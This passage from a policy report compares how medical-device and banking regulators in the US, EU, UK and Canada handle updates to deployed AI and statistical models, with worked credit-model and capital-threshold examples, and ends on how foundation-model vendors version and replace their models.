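An update that found four fewer of the 83 patients but otherwise performed the same could still fall within the comparison's margin, although it must also meet the original device's overall targets.

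A more serious problem is the age of the test data, which date from 2005 to 2018. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA warned that results might not generalise to scans from modern equipment and that the recorded diagnoses might not reflect current practice. It found only a "small probable benefit" and required a post-launch study using modern scans. Imvaria then tested the update on the same 300 patients, which is a fair way to compare the two versions but cannot resolve the FDA's doubts about the first version.

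### Performance after authorisation

The Fibresolve data help separate errors caused by an update from other errors. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, so that weakness was there at launch. Modern scanners could reduce accuracy even if Imvaria never changed the software. Only the two negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one got wrong, can be attributed to the update. Imvaria could detect them because it ran both versions on the same patients and knew their diagnoses.

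Reports from hospitals are much less useful for this purpose. *AEGIS*, an article on overseeing medical AI after launch, points out that the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because that is not a reportable event. A missed tumour might lead to a report, but a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 89% would not by itself. A shortage of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device still works as well as it did.

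Investigators may also lack a baseline for a device's performance. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reported on an analysis of 903 AI devices, only 505 (55.9%) of which had clinical performance studies available at clearance. If one of the others later performs badly, it will be hard to tell whether its performance has declined or was always poor.

The FDA attributed most software failures in its recall figures from the 1990s to changes made after release, but that pattern may not hold for AI. *AEGIS* notes that manufacturers generally lock AI models once they are on the market. Locking a model prevents bad updates, but the model can still lose accuracy as hospitals change their equipment or treat different patients.

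The FDA, which had been authorising AI devices for 30 years, asked the public in September 2025 how to measure their performance in real use and how to detect and respond to changes over time.

### Why so few devices have a plan

Dabek and colleagues suggest that low use may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and conclude that "unidentified barriers" remain. Inexperience is unlikely to be the main barrier, because they found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience.

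Novelty probably explains part of the slow uptake. Joshua Oyster, a lawyer who advises device companies, told Medtech Insight in October 2024 that many were waiting to see whether plans proved useful. By then, Brendan O'Leary, a former FDA official, had counted roughly three dozen authorised devices with plans, after a sharp rise that year. His count may include devices without AI, so it is hard to compare with the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found by the end of 2025, but the two figures show no sign of a rush after the final guidance. Oyster compared plans with an older FDA programme that lets outside reviewers assess 510(k) applications. The programme's share of submissions fell from 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% in 2020, so a slow start does not always lead to wide use.

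There is some evidence that the time and work involved matter too. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss a plan with the agency before they apply, and Oyster doubted that this would save time overall. Innolitics' *PCCPs* tells manufacturers to expect to supply a lot of detail, and suggests that a plan may not yet be worth pursuing if it adds little value. Innolitics is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, although this advice could lose it business.

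Review times give a rough idea of the burden of getting a plan authorized. FDA records show that the agency cleared an earlier version of Contour ProtégéAI+, without a plan, in 27 days. Version 2.0, which had a plan, took 179 days, according to 510k Database's *K253270 Contour ProtégéAI+* (2026). The plan may not explain the difference, because version 2.0 also introduced a new architecture and went through the traditional 510(k) process, whereas the earlier version used the "Special" one. Applications that mainly added a plan to an existing device are better evidence. Apple's took 87 days and Imvaria's, for Fibresolve, took 130, according to FDA records. A manufacturer that could get each update cleared in 27 days could complete four updates in those 130 days.

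The evidence for narrow eligibility is weaker. A plan can cover only changes the manufacturer foresees when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an article on similar plans for Europe, argues that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee them. Oyster worried that reviewers would disagree about what the FDA means by a "limited number" of modifications. But the agency has since let Imvaria change its model's architecture and MIM add entirely new models, so the limits look looser in practice than he feared. The public record lists only authorised plans, so it does not show how many manufacturers had to narrow or withdraw theirs during review.

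Some manufacturers may have little need for a plan. They can make minor changes without a submission, and those that leave their models locked have no updates to authorise in advance. One way to test this explanation is to count how often the makers of the 751 devices without a plan returned to the FDA with an updated model. If many did so repeatedly, cost or eligibility would be a more likely explanation than lack of need.

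## What must a bank do when a model changes?

From 2011 to 2026, US banks and their examiners judged model changes by SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the same text in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2.

### How SR 11-7 worked

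The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be entirely expert opinion, as long as the output was a number. The definition therefore covered both a formula for the chance that a borrower will default and a spreadsheet that turns managers' opinions into a loss forecast.

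The agencies thought model risk came mainly from errors in a model and from people using a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a model built on mortgage customers may rank them well but fail on credit card applicants. A bank may therefore need to retest a model when the bank's customers change, even if nobody has altered the model.

The guiding principle was effective challenge, which requires a reviewer who understands the model, gains nothing from its approval and has enough standing to get it changed. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warns about relying on a model's users for this, because they are less likely to question a result that favours them. For example, a lending team with sales targets may be slow to complain about a model that approves too many loans.

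Validation had three parts. Reviewers assessed conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions suited the model's purpose. They used ongoing monitoring to check that the model was running as designed and still fitted the bank's customers and markets. Monitoring included benchmarking against another model or data source, and analysing cases where staff overrode the model. Reviewers also carried out outcomes analysis, comparing forecasts with what later happened. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses a period the developers did not use to build the model.

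The FDIC's edition of *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) called on banks to validate material changes in a model's structure or technique, and every redevelopment, before implementing them. It advised independent review and caution for recalibrations, which adjust a model's numbers without redesigning it. The agencies also recommended testing the old and new versions against the same real outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one. Only approved people were to alter the model's code, and the bank was to log every change. The agencies did not define a "material" change, so each bank decided for itself what counted as one.

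### What SR 26-2 changed

SR 26-2 is much shorter. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a smaller bank with unusually heavy or complex model use may need it too. The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; excludes simple arithmetic, fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI |
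| Changes | Validate material changes and all redevelopment before implementation | Timing, nature and frequency of validation depend partly on the "frequency and scope of model changes" |
| Periodic review | At least once a year for every model | No fixed interval |
| Models that matter little | Less rigorous work | Identify them, and watch for conditions that would make them matter |
| Use before validation | Possible if validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data, or under a temporary exception | Possible in some circumstances, for example an urgent business need |
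| Vendor models | Obtain the vendor's development evidence, test results and known limitations; validate the bank's own use; plan for losing the vendor | Understand the model's design, data and performance; validate it and monitor its results |

The new wording on changes is hard to apply because a bank could take frequent changes as a reason to validate a model more often, or to save up several changes and validate them together. The Federal Reserve also now says that validation generally happens before a model's "first use", but a recalibrated model may have been in use for years. No sentence in SR 26-2 clearly says that validation should come before the new version goes live.

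SR 11-7 already let control staff grant temporary exceptions so that a bank could use a model before validation, subject to deadlines and limits on use. The consultancy KPMG nevertheless lists use before validation among the new flexibilities. The main difference is that the agencies now give business urgency as an example of a good reason for it. KPMG also calls the compensating controls "strict", which is stronger than the agencies' wording. Under the new text, a bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them and decide which controls are appropriate.

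SR 26-2 cut more from the provisions on vendor models. Under SR 11-7, banks were to expect vendors to monitor their products, disclose the results and make suitable updates. Banks were also to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, in case the vendor closed or either side ended the contract. SR 26-2 omits both points but keeps the principle that a bank should check a vendor model against the bank's own outcomes. Neither document calls for vendors to give notice before they change a model, so a bank that wants notice has to negotiate for it.

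SR 26-2 also drops some other controls, including side-by-side testing of old and new versions, the logging of code changes and the analysis of overrides. Banks can still do all of these, and many probably will. SR 26-2 mostly describes what "sound practice involves", whereas SR 11-7 repeatedly states what banks "should" do. Examiners also have less detail to work from, because the OCC withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models on the same day.

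### Recalibrating a credit-default model

A hypothetical bank has $80 billion in assets and makes 500,000 personal loans a year, worth $6 billion in all. One of its models estimates the chance that an applicant for one of these loans will default within a year. More borrowers have been defaulting than the model predicted, so the developers raise every applicant's predicted odds of default by about 30%. They do not change the variables or their relative weights, so applicants keep the same rank order.

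The bank first assesses the model's materiality, which under SR 26-2 depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. A model used to decide $6 billion of lending a year is very likely material. The bank also needs to judge the size of the change. Higher estimates will push some applicants past the cut-off for approval and affect any other models that use those estimates, such as those for setting interest rates or loss reserves.

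Supervisors have asked for more if a model helps set the bank's own capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Relating to Notifications of Material Changes to Advanced Systems* (2014) applied to banks under the "advanced approaches" capital rule, which relies on banks' internal models. These banks were to report a material change at least 30 days before the start of the quarter in which it would take effect, along with a cumulative history of earlier changes. Supervisors aimed to give preliminary feedback within 90 to 120 days, so a change could take effect before they had replied. But for one method of measuring the risk that a trading partner defaults, the capital rule required approval for a material change. The agencies did not include the 2014 document among those that SR 26-2 replaced.

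The conceptual review comes next, in which reviewers try to establish why defaults rose. If the whole economy has weakened, raising every estimate by the same proportion may be reasonable. If the bank has started taking applicants from a price-comparison website, the extra defaults may come from a group that was rare in the original data. The uniform increase would then overstate the risk of the bank's established customers. Reviewers should also check that small changes to inputs such as income do not cause large jumps in the estimate.

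The bank runs the back-test on 10,000 loans that were not used in the recalibration and are now at least a year old. It groups the loans into five bands by score.

| Score band | Loans | Defaults forecast by old version | Defaults forecast by new version | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 1,000 | 120 | 150 | 190 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 105 | 134 | 140 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 80 | 103 | 95 |
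| 4 | 2,500 | 50 | 65 | 52 |
| 5 (safest) | 3,000 | 30 | 39 | 28 |
| All | 10,000 | 385 | 491 | 505 |

Judged by the total number of defaults, the recalibration looks successful. There were 505 defaults. If the new estimates were right and each borrower defaulted independently, the total would fall between about 450 and 532 in 95% of samples. With the old version's estimates, the range would be 348 to 422.

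The results by band are worse. In band 1, the new version's range is 128 to 172 defaults, but 190 borrowers defaulted. The new version is also less accurate than the old one for the safest customers, in bands 4 and 5. Those bands had 80 defaults in total, which the old version forecast exactly, while the new version forecasts 104. The bank could now refuse or overcharge reliable borrowers whose risk it used to estimate correctly.

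A reviewer with enough authority would probably send this model back. A uniform increase cannot correct estimates that are much too low at one end of the scale and about right at the other, so the developers may have to redesign the model. Until then, the bank could keep the old version and manually raise its estimates for band 1. Under SR 11-7, a comparison like this would have had to show an improvement, but the agencies never said whether a better total could make up for worse results in some bands.

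The back-test has three limits. A recession affects many borrowers at once, so defaults are not independent and the true ranges are wider than these. The bank also sees outcomes only for people it lent to, so it cannot tell whether it was right to reject the others. Finally, a one-year forecast takes a year to check, which is why SR 11-7 recommended adding early-warning measures. For example, the bank might count borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months.

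### What a stability index can reveal

Banks can detect a change in their applicants much sooner than a change in defaults. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the bank built the model:

PSI = sum over all bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

Suppose that each band originally held 20% of applicants, and that the shares have since moved towards the riskier bands.

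| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 5 (safest) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

Analysts often treat a result below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift and anything higher as a large one. These cut-offs are only a convention, and neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 mentions them. They also ignore sample size. With 100 recent applicants in five bands, random variation alone would produce an index of about 0.04 on average. With 10,000, the average would be about 0.0004, so a bank with that many applicants can be confident that 0.135 reflects a real shift.

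The index doesn't show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. It would still be 0.135 if 10% of applicants were now in the riskiest band and 30% in the safest. It also doesn't measure defaults. It could rise because the bank is attracting riskier applicants, even if the model still forecasts accurately in every band. In a recession, the default rate could double while the index stayed at zero. The bank also has to score both groups of applicants with the same version of the model. If it defines the bands by predicted default rate, a recalibration will move people between bands even if the applicants are identical.

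The index is useful here because the share of applicants in band 1 has grown from 20% to 30%, and the back-test found that the new version underestimates defaults most in that band.

Unlike a device manufacturer with a PCCP, the bank can change its thresholds without asking anyone.

### What supervisors can still act on

A bank will not face criticism merely for departing from SR 26-2, but it can still face criticism for violating the law or engaging in an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The OCC and the FDIC defined "unsafe or unsound" in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. The rule covers supervision in general, so it also affects how examiners handle weak model controls.

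The rule (Federal Register, 2026) has two main conditions. The bank's conduct must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The conduct must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Merely possible harm is not enough. The agencies declined to set a numerical threshold for material harm, but the threshold is lower for larger, riskier or more complex banks.

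Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, sets out three levels of response. An unsafe or unsound practice can lead to formal enforcement, such as an order to stop. The next level down is a "matter requiring attention", which obliges the bank to correct a problem. To issue one, examiners need only reasonably expect material harm or find an actual violation of banking law. Anything less serious is a "supervisory observation", which the bank does not have to act on.

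If the bank uses the recalibrated model without the back-test, and a year's loans resemble the 10,000 in the test, band 1 will produce 2,000 more defaults than forecast. At a loss of $8,000 each, the total is $16 million, and an examiner might find it hard to call that material for an $80 billion bank. The examiner could look at personal lending separately, since the agencies allow a closer look at individual business lines in riskier banks. Otherwise the missing test may lead only to an observation. Overcharging reliable customers would not count as harm to the bank's financial condition.

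Examiners can still use observations to support the bank's ratings, and a poor management rating can restrict a banking group's activities and slow its applications. Other authorities also keep their own powers. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but it has adopted a similar standard through guidance, which it could reverse more easily. State supervisors have not changed their approach, and the federal consumer protection bureau retains its authority over larger banks.

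### The dispute over looser guidance

The main arguments for SR 26-2 are that it saves staff time and matches the effort spent reviewing a model to its risk. If a bank has 600 models and spends five working days on each annual review, the reviews take 3,000 working days a year, including days spent on models that have not changed and affect very little. KPMG describes the new approach as a move away from "validating everything", so that experts can concentrate on the models with the highest risk. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation, which suggests that some banks or examiners had treated annual validation as a requirement.

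Supporters of the OCC and FDIC rule made a related complaint that supervision focused too much on procedure. One told the agencies that a high percentage of supervisory findings concerned non-financial risks, and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. The agencies agreed that examiners should prioritize material financial risks over policies, process and documentation.

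These complaints are reasonable, but they overstate how rigid SR 11-7 was. It let banks scale their work to the risk, and an annual review could simply confirm that the previous validation still held. Much of the burden may have come from how banks and examiners applied it. SR 26-2 contains no estimate of what annual reviews cost or how many errors they found, so it is hard to tell how much money the change will save or what errors will go undetected.

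One argument against the change is that a fixed review date does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. In the example, the mix of applicants shifted without any action by the model's developers. SR 26-2 still recommends ongoing monitoring but lets the bank decide how often to do it. In 2011, the agencies argued that continued validation was an important check in good times, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic. A bank that reviews its models only when results disappoint would lose that check.

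The lighter treatment of immaterial models also depends on banks classifying them honestly. MathWorks' *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026), a software company's blog post, says a bank must be able to defend the label and explain how it would know if the model became material. That is good advice, but an examiner who disagrees with the label now has less power to insist on changing it. Sanneh's *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (2026) reported that the enforcement rule gives banks more of the responsibility for managing downside risk.

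Opponents of that rule argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that commenters had not shown this link and that the claim did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. They also said the new standard would have let examiners act on Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates before it failed in 2023, though the case for acting would have been harder to establish then than it appears in hindsight. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the higher standard for criticism, partly because it could hinder oversight of risks that AI makes worse.

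Dropping the annual review is easier to defend than weakening the wording on changes. A stable model with little influence may not need attention every year. But old test results are least reliable when a model changes materially, and validating the new version before use is cheaper than correcting a year of bad loans. Large banks may continue to validate changes before use anyway. Crowell & Moring advises them to keep tracking examiners' observations and recording their decisions, since examiners under a future administration could be stricter.

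## How do other countries decide which model changes need approval?

Regulators outside the United States mainly sort changes by kind, such as whether a device has a new purpose, or by how much the change affects a number they care about. Medical regulators rely on the first method, while EU bank supervisors use both.

### Medical devices in the EU and UK

The EU relies on notified bodies, rather than a central agency like the FDA, to assess the manufacturer of any device above the lowest risk class. A notified body is usually a private organisation that a national government has designated. Under Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation (2017), the riskiest devices get their own certificate. Their manufacturers need the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the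 certificate or start a new assessment. For other devices, the manufacturer reports plans for substantial changes to its quality system or its range of products, so fewer individual updates need approval in advance.

In the EU, medical devices certified under older directives can stay on sale for a transition period, provided there is no "significant change" in their design or intended purpose. EU guidance on these devices generally treats a changed algorithm as significant, but not a bug fix or a security patch. A manufacturer that retrained an older AI model for reading medical images could therefore have to certify the whole product under the newer law. This gives it a reason not to update the model, even if an update would help patients.

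Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on the same directives and give a similar role to "approved bodies". The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the system and has worked with the FDA and Health Canada on five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans, listed in AI Standards Hub's *Frameworks and principles*. The principles describe good practice and do not by themselves let a British manufacturer skip an approval.

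### "Substantial modification" under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to pass a second test, called a conformity assessment. These include credit-scoring systems, listed in Annex III, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The assessment checks a system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The bank's complaint-handling assistant is probably not high-risk, so it would not need this assessment.

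*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer continues to use it. *Recital 128* explains that the term covers any change to the system's intended purpose and any change that may affect its compliance with the Act, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The law then treats the modified system as new. Few providers write their own operating systems, so the example suggests that a supplier's change can count as a substantial modification.

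Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but the exemption is written for systems that adapt automatically, whereas manufacturers generally lock medical AI models and retrain them between releases. However, under the definition in Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, so a manufacturer could argue that planned retraining of a locked model is exempt too.

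A vendor's unannounced update fits neither provision well, because a provider can't plan for a change without knowing what it will be or when it will arrive.

Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the new assessment themselves, so a substantial modification means more testing and paperwork but no wait for permission. For most medical AI, the assessment is part of the notified body's work.

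None of these high-risk rules applies yet. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explained that technical standards and national assessment arrangements were running late. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
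| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, shows that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The amended Act lets the Commission limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, so device manufacturers may end up with fewer duties.

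Article 111 of the EU AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. One large update to an older credit-scoring system could therefore make it subject to the whole Act.

### An international outline for change-control plans

A manufacturer that sells the same software in several countries would prefer to write one plan for all of them. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised a common outline for such plans in August 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The outline, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), has the same three parts as the FDA's version but covers all medical device software, not only AI. A plan should be bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent to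 users, and suited to the product's whole life. As with the FDA's plans, every change must stay within the original intended use, and a version that fails its tests must not go live.

Under the outline, pass marks should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. IMDRF pays more attention than most regulators to local changes, which adapt the software to one hospital or even one patient. These changes could make a product more accurate for the people it serves, but they also increase the number of versions in use. IMDRF warns that some countries may not allow local changes.

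Regulators do not have to follow the outline, and it does not settle which changes a plan may include. A plan is useful only for changes that would otherwise need authorisation, and countries differ on which changes those are. The same retraining could therefore need a plan in one country and only a file note in another. Some countries may also let manufacturers make minor edits to an authorised plan without new authorisation.

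IMDRF suggests that manufacturers worried about delaying a launch can leave the plan out of their first application and submit it with their first change. That might have suited some of the many US manufacturers that have not sought a plan.

IMDRF makes no provision for a foundation model that an outside vendor may replace. The manufacturer must describe each planned change specifically enough for a regulator to assess it. The manufacturer could name the tests that any replacement model must pass, but it could say little about the replacement itself, which may not exist when the regulator reviews the plan.

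### Changes to European banks' capital models

EU banking law is much more exact, at least for models that determine how much capital a bank needs. Supervisors let some banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. These estimates help determine the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank's minimum capital is 8% of this total, before various additions. If a new model rates the same loans as safer, the total falls and the bank needs less capital. The bank gains from a model that understates risk, so its supervisor has good reason to review changes before they take effect.

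The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to banks' credit-risk rating systems into three groups. A rating system is the set of models, data and procedures that a bank uses for one type of lending. The regulation's percentage thresholds apply to the fall in risk-weighted assets for credit risk.

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
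|---|---|
| A fall of 1.5% for the whole banking group, or 15% for the rating system | Obtain permission first |
| A fall of at least 5% for the rating system | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Anything else | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

The bank applies the old and new versions of the model to the same loans at the same date, so that growth in lending does not distort the comparison. It may not split one material change into several smaller ones. If it is unsure which group a change belongs to, it must choose the strictest.

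As well as the percentages, the test includes an annex of changes that need permission whatever their size, such as a different definition of default, a new modelling approach or the use of a rating system for a new type of borrower. A second list gives changes that need two months' notice.

Suppose a banking group has €250 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, including €20 billion under its mortgage rating system. The bank changes how much weight the mortgage model gives to income and existing debt. Risk-weighted assets for the same mortgages fall from €20 billion to €18.4 billion.

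Fall for the rating system = (20 − 18.4) / 20 = 8%

Fall for the group = (20 − 18.4) / 250 = 0.64%

The change would lower the bank's minimum capital by €128 million, which is 8% of €1.6 billion. Neither figure reaches the threshold for permission, but 8% is above the 5% threshold that requires two months' notice. The bank must also check whether the new weights significantly change how borrowers rank or how they are spread across risk grades. If they do, it needs permission, although the bank itself defines "significant".

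Other changes to the same mortgage system would come out differently:

| Change | Rating system | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, as above | −8% | −0.64% | Two months' notice |
| The same weights, plus a second part of the same change that the bank had scheduled for later | −16% | −1.28% | Permission |
| Yearly recalibration on the latest data, with no listed change | +20% | +1.6% | Notice afterwards |
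| A neural network in place of a simple regression | 0% | 0% | Permission, because the modelling approach is new |

The third row shows that only decreases count. A 20% rise would be a large change in the model's estimate of mortgage risk, but it doesn't count towards the thresholds because it would make the bank hold more capital. The same regulation counts changes in both directions for models of trading losses. Banks' newer trading models come under a separate regulation, which took effect on 3 November 2025 according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025). Under it, supervisors approve material changes and receive four weeks' notice of the rest.

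### A proposal to require fewer approvals

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, wants supervisors to approve fewer changes. Its *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) keeps the thresholds of 1.5%, 15% and 5% but shortens the list of changes that need permission regardless of size. Banks' requests had come to dominate supervisors' work, leaving less time to look into emerging risks. Banks complained that some approvals had taken several years and that they could not use the improved models while they waited.

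Under the draft, a bank could usually add a risk factor, or recalibrate a model after cleaning up its data, by giving two months' notice. It would need permission to switch from a simple linear model to a neural network, or to train the model to predict an outside agency's ratings instead of the defaults in its own records. It would also need permission for any change that fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers, though the bank would again choose how to measure this.

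The draft also covers changes to validation tests. A bank must give two months' notice before removing a test or lowering its pass mark, but it can report a stricter test after introducing it. Without a rule like this, a bank could weaken a test and then bring in a model that would have failed the old one.

Some respondents feared that reporting every recalibration would discourage banks from using machine learning. The EBA replied that credit risk is not supposed to change often, so a bank should examine closely why a model needs frequent updates. It also refused to exempt changes that supervisors had demanded, because it does not matter who initiates a change. On that reasoning, a vendor's change to part of a rating system is subject to the same rules as a change the bank makes itself.

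The EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March 2026, and the European Central Bank announced a faster approval process the same day. The Commission must endorse the draft before it becomes law, as A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* explains. In early July, the EU's legal database still listed the 2015 version of the regulation as current.

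### UK and Canadian guidance on other bank models

Most bank models do not set capital requirements, so these thresholds do not apply to them. For those models, the UK and Canada let each bank classify its own changes, much as US supervisors do under SR 26-2.

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It is aimed at banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, but the same principles apply to all their models, including AI. A bank groups its models into tiers by importance and complexity, and independent validators review new models and material changes more thoroughly in the higher tiers. A bank that buys a model from a vendor should make sure the validation meets the bank's own standards.

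SS1/23 also defines a model more broadly than SR 11-7 or SR 26-2, because it allows the output to be qualitative. A British bank would find it harder than an American one to argue that its complaint-handling assistant is not a model.

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published a new version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions rate the risk of each model and use the rating to decide how closely to review it, including after a modification. The same framework covers third-party models, so the institution is responsible for a vendor's update.

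Neither supervisor sets a percentage that triggers a review or asks to approve ordinary model changes. A bank can therefore decide that an update is immaterial and put it into use without telling anyone outside the bank. If a vendor replaces a model without saying so, the bank may not realise that it has a change to assess.

### What a percentage can miss

Percentage thresholds are quick to apply, and two banks with the same result will reach the same answer about whether a change needs approval. They can also catch a change that nobody thought to put on a list. The EBA found it hard to justify leaving a large fall in risk-weighted assets unreviewed just because the model change behind it matched no listed type.

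But the EBA also estimated that relying on thresholds alone would have cut the number of changes needing permission by about 70% over three years, a reduction it called unwarranted. Supervisors had been reviewing most of these changes because of their type rather than their effect on capital. Banks were repairing many of their models during that period, so the share may be different in future.

The gap exists partly because an effect can be small now and large later. The EBA noted that the effects of some fundamental changes to how a model ranks borrowers may show up only at another stage of the business cycle. A new mortgage model could give almost the same total as the old one while few people are losing their jobs, then diverge from it in a recession.

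A total can also stay the same while individual results change. The bank could copy the EU approach for its complaint-handling assistant and review any model update that changes the number of complaints flagged for fraud or discrimination by more than 5%. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 300 of 10,000 complaints, but the new one misses 40 genuine fraud complaints that the old one caught and flags 40 trivial ones instead. The update would not trigger a review, even though the specialist team would no longer handle those 40 customers' fraud complaints.

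Thresholds can also miss important changes, depending on what they measure. Those for credit models apply when required capital falls, so they offer no protection against a model that overstates borrowers' risk. If the recalibrated loan model in the previous section had helped to set an EU bank's capital, its higher default estimates would have raised the requirement and no threshold would have applied, even though the model overstated the risk of the safest borrowers. A change in a chatbot's tone, or in how readily it advises someone to see a doctor, may not affect any number that the regulator collects.

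Triggers based on the kind of change avoid some of these problems, but they only work if someone recognises the change. The EBA can list "a neural network in place of a regression" because a bank knows when it has done that. When a vendor replaces one version of its language model with another, the new version may behave quite differently even though its technical description is nearly identical. Device law would cover such a case because its broad wording includes any change that could affect safety. However, the manufacturer has to judge whether the change could do so, perhaps with little information from the vendor.

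| Rule | What triggers review | Who decides first | Approval before use? | Does a vendor's change count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | A change that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use; for lower-risk devices, substantial changes to the quality system or product range | Manufacturer | Yes, from the notified body, for the riskiest devices | Yes, if it has such an effect |
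| EU AI Act (high-risk rules not yet in application) | A change that may affect compliance, or a new intended purpose, unless planned in the first assessment | Provider | A new assessment; an outside body takes part for most medical AI but not for credit scoring | Probably, since the test is the effect on the system |
| UK device rules | Similar to the older EU directives | Manufacturer | Yes, from an approved body, for the riskiest devices | Yes, if it affects the certified device |
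| IMDRF outline (not binding) | A change outside the authorised plan that national law says needs authorisation | Manufacturer, under national law | Depends on the country | Not addressed |
| EU Regulation 529/2014 | A fall in risk-weighted assets of 1.5% (group) or 15% (rating system), or a listed type of change | Bank, using set criteria | Yes for material changes; two months' notice for the middle group | Yes, if it changes the rating system |
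| Bank of England SS1/23 | A change the bank considers material | Bank | Internal review only, unless capital rules also apply | Yes |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 (from May 2027) | A modification, with scrutiny that depends on the model's risk rating | Institution | Internal review only, unless capital rules also apply | Yes |

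## How do vendors change foundation models, and what notice do they give?

Most deployers rent a foundation model instead of running their own copy. Their software sends each request to the vendor's computers, along with the name of the model that should answer it. That name largely determines what the vendor can change without the deployer doing anything.

A pinned name refers to one release, and may include its date, as in `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. Microsoft describes the weights of the production-ready models it offers on its Azure cloud as fixed. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026, Google began routing all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stable model released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its changelog has no earlier warning, though the company may have emailed customers. A deployer using the old name would have kept getting answers,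 but from a model it might never have tested.

A moving name always points to the newest release. Google's `gemini-flash-latest` switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google promises to email customers two weeks before each switch. Customers can't always tell a moving name from a fixed one. For example, `claude-opus-4-5` has no date, but it refers to the same release as the dated name. An OpenAI customer asked in the forum thread *Clarification needed* whether the undated name for GPT-5 mini would keep working after the dated version was retired. OpenAI says both will stop working on 11 December 2026.

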